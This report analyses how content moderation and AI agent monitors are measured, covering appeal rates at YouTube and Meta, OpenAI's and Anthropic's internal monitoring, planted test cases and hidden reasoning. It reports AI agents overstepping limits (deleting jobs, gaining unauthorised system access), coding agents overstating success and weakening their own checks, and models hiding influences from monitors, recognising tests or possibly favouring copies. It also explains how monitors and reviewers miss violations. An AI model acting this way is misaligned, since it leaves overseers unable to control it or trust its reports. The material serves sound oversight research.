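In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review, choosing to risk removing too much rather than too little. It reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from about 6 million in the previous quarter. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%.

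In this case the reversal rate correctly signalled a loss of precision, which YouTube's deliberate change of policy almost certainly caused. The rate could not show how large the loss was, because users appealed so few removals. The signal also depended on YouTube still having people to judge the appeals.

Facebook lost reviewers at the same time but had fewer to spare for appeals. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that from early 2020 the company could not always offer an appeal, so some users could only tell it that they disagreed with a decision. Facebook left these cases out of its appeal figures until the second quarter of 2022. For two years, a drop in appeals could therefore mean either that Facebook had made fewer mistakes or that it had too few reviewers to handle appeals.

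Facebook discovered some labeling errors only after it regained some reviewer capacity in September 2020. It found that content it had removed that spring as violent or graphic had instead broken its rules on suicide and self-injury, and it corrected the published counts. An appeal might have upheld the removal without anyone noticing the wrong label, because the content still broke the rules.

### Meta's move to language models in 2026

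Meta is now deliberately replacing human reviewers with AI. In June 2026 it said that AI did half of its content review and would do more by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the target was more than 90% for certain kinds of content.

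Meta defends the change by saying that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesman gave these figures in July. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces a November statement in which Meta attributed the same figures to its "latest tests". Either newer tests gave identical results or the latest tests were at least four months old.

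Neither statement defines a mistake, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. A mistake is therefore probably a disagreement with an experienced reviewer, and the people the AI outperformed are probably ordinary moderators. If so, the 13% is based on an agreement rate. Meta does not specify whether the experienced reviewers judge blind.

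The improvement may also be modest. If moderators wrongly remove 9 posts in every 100 removals, 13% fewer mistakes would mean about 8. If they find half of all violations, finding 10% more would mean 55%. Moderation can also get worse for some groups even when the average improves. Suppose all languages start with the same error rate, then mistakes fall by 20% in languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions and rise by 50% in the rest. Overall, there would be 13% fewer mistakes.

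Meta employees told the Guardian that AI systems misjudge nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rules, according to Harrison Dupré. One employee spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*.

These accounts do not contradict the 13% reduction in mistakes per decision. Employees hear about only some mistakes and cannot count the rest. Wrongful removals could also rise despite the lower error rate if the number of decisions grew by more than 15%. Meta says that users can appeal, and that its older tools, not the new language models, banned the five account holders whose cases the New York Times raised in July. If the older tools were responsible, those cases are not evidence against the language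 models.

They do raise the question of whether people or software decide appeals. One of the five, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Constantin writes that an automated system rejected her appeal and that Meta's reply ruled out another review. Yet Meta says people have the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. If software does decide such appeals, the reversal rate measures how often one automated system disagrees with another, and it could fall to zero because both have the same faults.

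EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the human review queue when it is confident that they break no rules. This lets moderators concentrate on likely violations, but they don't see the posts that the model wrongly cleared, so those errors are never recorded as disagreements.

Meta could measure its AI without its former workforce. If precision is 91%, carefully labelling about 3,100 randomly chosen removals would estimate it to within one percentage point either way. Doing the same for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 75,000 labels in total. Estimating a prevalence of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 labelled views in a simple random sample, though sampling risky content more heavily reduces the number. The cost of this labelling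 explains the appeal of AI labellers, but a fairly small team could still check them against a blind sample.

Meta says people will continue to measure performance. The Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on some of Meta's moderation decisions, has recommended that the company continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. It has also asked Meta to publish the share of automated removals that human reviewers reverse. Meta replied that it had set up such an audit or already did this work, but according to the Board, it has published nothing to show this.

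## Company reports: monitors of AI agents and tests with planted cases

Outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish about monitoring its own AI agents, because nobody appeals when the monitor misjudges one. On social media, by contrast, users complain when a platform removes the wrong post, and an outside body can sometimes rule on the dispute. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about monitoring their internal agents. At both, a language model reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and people review some of what it flags.

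### Coverage and review at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Its monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning, and the more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that the system covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests. None reached the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Reviewers' agreement with the alerts cannot show whether the monitor missed any scheming.

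Anthropic monitors a smaller share of its traffic. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it describes two monitors. The first reads the agent's output, including its reasoning, in all traffic with lengthy reasoning from the most common agent tools. The second also reads the prompts. It checks everything the first monitor flags, a random 25% of exchanges in which agents from those tools take actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Automatic filters then discard most of the flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

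An agent's work usually consists of many exchanges, so a monitor that samples 25% of them is likely to read part of any violation that is visible in several. If a violation is visible in ten exchanges, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a violation visible in a single exchange has one chance in 500 of being read, and an agent would have to commit about 350 such violations before the monitor was more likely than not to read one. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

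Violations outside the monitored traffic do not affect the agreement rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Neither the agent nor the employee who started it was monitored, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

The same commentary describes a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used Claude without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so about 133 million exchanges produced no flags to review. Like the scans that never reached the Mayo Clinic's algorithms, these exchanges would not have changed an agreement rate, but a count of flags from each source would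 have revealed the fault in the first week if the contractors' traffic normally produced flags. Anthropic later scanned the stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

### What GovAI found missing

OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor works is a form of agreement with employees. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, and it found others they had not reported. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

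Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations, 200 obvious and 800 subtle, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones but only 40% of the subtle ones, for an overall sensitivity of 52%. If employees report 50 violations, all of them obvious, the monitor will have flagged every one. With only ten reports, a perfect record would be compatible with a sensitivity of about 70% even for obvious cases.

Anthropic relies more on planted cases, which in this setting are transcripts made to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. GovAI's criticism is that the company reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a person. It recommends that companies do five things:

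1. Report the share of model output they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of planted transcripts that the whole pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the planted transcripts resemble plausible real attacks, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

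The second and third figures matter because losses multiply along the pipeline, as they do in a legal document search.

Anthropic's April report contains one small test of the second figure. The company put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four passed all the filters. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The filters discard 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real violations they then discard. The monitor flagged the exchanges in two real incidents where Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filters did not pass them on.

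A stricter filter could raise the share of flags that reviewers confirm but also miss more violations, as with the software update in the running example.

The fourth figure, the time to detection, can be long. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, whose test environment mistakenly had internet access. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

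GovAI's third figure tests the reviewers, who can also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's training environments for tasks a model can pass by cheating. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. On a dashboard, each dismissal would have looked like a mistake by the monitor, and retuning the monitor to agree with the reviewers would have taught it to ignore real faults. Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

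### Validating agent monitors against labels

Researchers who build such monitors usually compare them with human labels before using them. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, had people label 120 cases in which an irrelevant detail had changed a model's behaviour. The labellers did not see the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's verdicts matched the labels in 88.3% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.73, "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale).

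The experiment that produced these labels shows that such agreement can guarantee little. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave seven models a task, such as choosing between two flights, and then repeated it with a passing remark that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. If the model switched flights, the remark had probably influenced it. A monitor based on GPT-5, which had been told which remark to look for, then read the model's reasoning and decided whether it revealed the influence.

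The monitor detected only 16% of the switches in everyday choices like this one, but 93% when the models were choosing software for a coding task. The human labels could not have exposed this difference, because the reviewers, like the monitor, judged whether the reasoning reveals the influence. When it doesn't, a careful person and a good monitor will both answer no. Duzan and Cooper Stickland could count the missed cases only because they had run each task with and without the remark.

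A larger project had a language model judge whether coding agents in 8,600 real sessions had overstated their success or weakened the checks on their own work. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each behaviour, tried it on 100 random sessions, and rewrote it after reading cases the judge had marked as severe. They also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on a small set of transcripts. A second model then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it, and the researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed.

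In the public part of the data, the judge found severe weakening of checks in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The validation was designed mainly to prevent false alarms, so it is better evidence that these cases are real than that there are no others. The second model was given only the severe verdicts, so it could lower the count but not raise it. The researchers found misleading omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge had to check the entire transcript for something absent. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, so the 1.9% rate may not apply to other users.

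Benchmarks with known labels measure misses directly. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, from insecure code to invented citations, and paired each with a harmless response to the same request. They tested 22 language models as monitors and reported each model's miss rate (1 minus sensitivity) and false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity).

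Yang and colleagues found that the open-source models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and that most missed a large fraction of the misbehaviour. Commercial models such as GPT-5 Mini missed far less. Monitors that missed less generally raised more false alarms.

Half the cases in the benchmark are misbehaviour, so misses lower accuracy much more there than in live use. A monitor with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% is right on 77.5% of the benchmark. In a stream where 1% of cases are violations, the same monitor would agree with a faultless reviewer 94.7% of the time.

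The labels are also more reliable than those in real traffic. For responses that exploit loopholes in a task, Yang and colleagues kept an example as misbehaviour only if two experts independently agreed on it. But this removes the debatable cases, on which monitors probably make more mistakes.

### When the reasoning is hidden

The flight experiment suggests how a monitor could weaken over time without agreement falling. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A monitor that depends on written reasoning then has less evidence, and so does a reviewer who reads the same transcript.

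Suppose the monitor and the reviewer each catch 90% of the violations that are apparent from the reasoning and 5% of those that are not, and that within each group their errors are independent. This is how they compare as hidden violations become more common:

| Share of violations that are hidden | Monitor's sensitivity | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 82% |
| Half | 47.5% | 86% |
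| All | 5% | 90.5% |

Agreement rises because the monitor and the human reviewer increasingly pass the same violations. Blind review and random sampling do not help, nor does a second reviewer who has only the same transcript. This is an extreme form of the shared errors in the agreement formula, because the evidence itself causes them.

Ordinary changes to a product can have the same effect. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland told the models to focus on practical factors, as a developer might to reduce bias, the models still switched flights and other choices almost as often, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. If a reviewer and the monitor had both caught exactly the influences that the reasoning revealed, they would have agreed on every case before and after the change, even though both missed 84% of the influences before it and 95% after.

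Visible reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. In another version of the experiment, the models had to trace a chain of company ownership to find which airline the criticism applied to. Detection on comparable cases rose from 12% to 51%. Without written reasoning, the accuracy of the weaker models tested dropped substantially with chains of 6 links, but the two strongest models needed chains of 15 links to show such a drop. All seven models are older than today's best, which can probably do more without written reasoning.

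Reviewers who share a blind spot with the monitor can overcome it only if they have evidence the monitor lacks. They might check which files an agent changed, rerun its tests, or repeat the task with a suspicious detail removed. These checks take longer than reading a transcript, so an operator could reserve them for a small random sample. The UK AI Security Institute warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

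### Planted cases in airports and hospitals

Planted cases get around part of this problem because the operator knows the correct verdict in advance. Airport security has the longest experience with them. Since the late 1990s, X-ray machines have used "threat image projection" software, which occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. The software records both outcomes, so the airport gets a running estimate of each screener's sensitivity without waiting for real threats.

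These estimates take time to become useful. If a screener detects 80% of artificial threats and sees ten a month, most monthly scores will fall between about 55% and 100% by chance alone. An airport can detect a decline across all its screeners much sooner than a decline in one of them.

Planting threats also makes targets less rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

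The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

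Reviewers of AI agents are most at risk of missing violations when they check the transcripts that the monitor passed. Even after the software update in the running example, a sample of 2,000 passes contains only about ten violations. If reviewers miss three of them because they have stopped expecting any, the operator will estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 59% instead of 50%. The risk is lower for reviewers who check flags, since nearly a third of the healthy monitor's flags are real violations.

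Adding 100 planted violations to the 2,000 passes would raise the share of violations from 0.5% to about 5%. Going by the laboratory results, reviewers would then also find more of the real violations. This improvement would probably end when the planting did, so if an operator tested reviewers for one month a year, the score would overstate how well they did in the other eleven.

### Planting cases for a monitor

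An operator can plant transcripts in the monitor's input, to test the monitor and its filters, or in the reviewers' queue, as Meta does with its unannounced known-answer jobs. An operator that plants them in the monitor's input and tracks them through human review gets GovAI's second and third figures together.

Planting 20 violations is enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 50%. Reviewers would otherwise have to read 2,000 random transcripts to find that many. The test result also does not depend on the base rate, so a rise in violations cannot hide a loss of sensitivity.

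Planted violations measure the monitor's sensitivity only to the kinds of violations somebody thought to plant. They do not show how often the monitor raises false alarms, so the operator still has to estimate that from the reviewed flags.

Anthropic's own tests show how much this last point matters. The company compared two versions of the monitor that reads prompts, one that answers at once and a later one that reasons before it answers. Anthropic reports these flag rates, among others:

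| What the monitor read | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts written by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts selected for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy found by a tester from METR, an independent evaluator | About 0% | About 0% |
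| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

If ordinary traffic is almost all harmless, the later monitor's Youden's J is about 0.99 on the synthetic transcripts, 0.70 on the selected internal ones and zero on METR's best strategy. An average over these groups would depend more on how many transcripts of each kind Anthropic happened to include than on how well the monitor works. The later version did better than the earlier one on the synthetic transcripts and slightly worse on the internal ones, but the internal difference was one transcript out of seven, which could easily be chance.

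The monitor may still be useful despite the near-zero rate. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find and use such strategies unless their instructions describe them, but this is a judgment about the agent, and tests of the monitor can't confirm it.

### Realism, leakage and recognition

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) studies how a monitor's measured miss rate varies with the way evaluators generate the planted cases. Operators cannot fully correct for this variation, because they do not know what a future agent's violations will look like. They can, however, report results separately for each source of planted cases and add transcripts of real incidents as they are discovered. Even unrealistic cases can serve as an anchor set for detecting changes in the monitor itself.

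However, a fixed set of planted transcripts can leak into a later monitor's training data. The new monitor may then recognise those cases and score well on the test without having become better at catching anything else. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a small model on more than 150,000 labelled examples, none of which shared a solution with their benchmark. The model improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and not reliably on new kinds. Operators therefore need to keep some cases private and replace others regularly.

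People learn to recognise planted cases too. An airport screener may notice that an artificial gun has unnaturally sharp edges, and a reviewer may notice that planted transcripts are shorter than real ones or always arrive on Mondays. Suppose reviewers recognise 40% of the planted transcripts and escalate all of those, and escalate the rest at the same rate as real violations. If that rate is 90%, their score on planted cases is 94%. If it drops to 50%, the score is still 70%. The same arithmetic applies to reviewers who copy the monitor's verdict. An operator can check whether reviewers recognise planted cases by asking them, after they have given their verdicts, to guess which transcripts were planted.

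The monitor may also recognise a test, since it is a language model. Anthropic notes on its alignment research blog that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and it found signs of such awareness in some of its test runs. Anthropic looked most closely at runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a monitor examines obviously artificial transcripts more carefully than real ones, planted cases will overstate its sensitivity.

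A monitor might also be lenient toward another copy of the same model. Anthropic ran a few small tests in which a model acting as monitor had a reason to overlook another copy's misconduct. It saw no sign of favouritism, but says the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

Real incidents avoid the problem of realism because nobody invented them. After discovering the fourth case of unauthorised access, Anthropic scanned about 481 million stored transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found all four known incidents again, but four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40%. Anthropic also knew about the four when it widened the search, so it may have designed the scan in ways that favoured finding them. Its first search, run before it knew about the January incident, missed that incident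 because the search did not include its transcripts.
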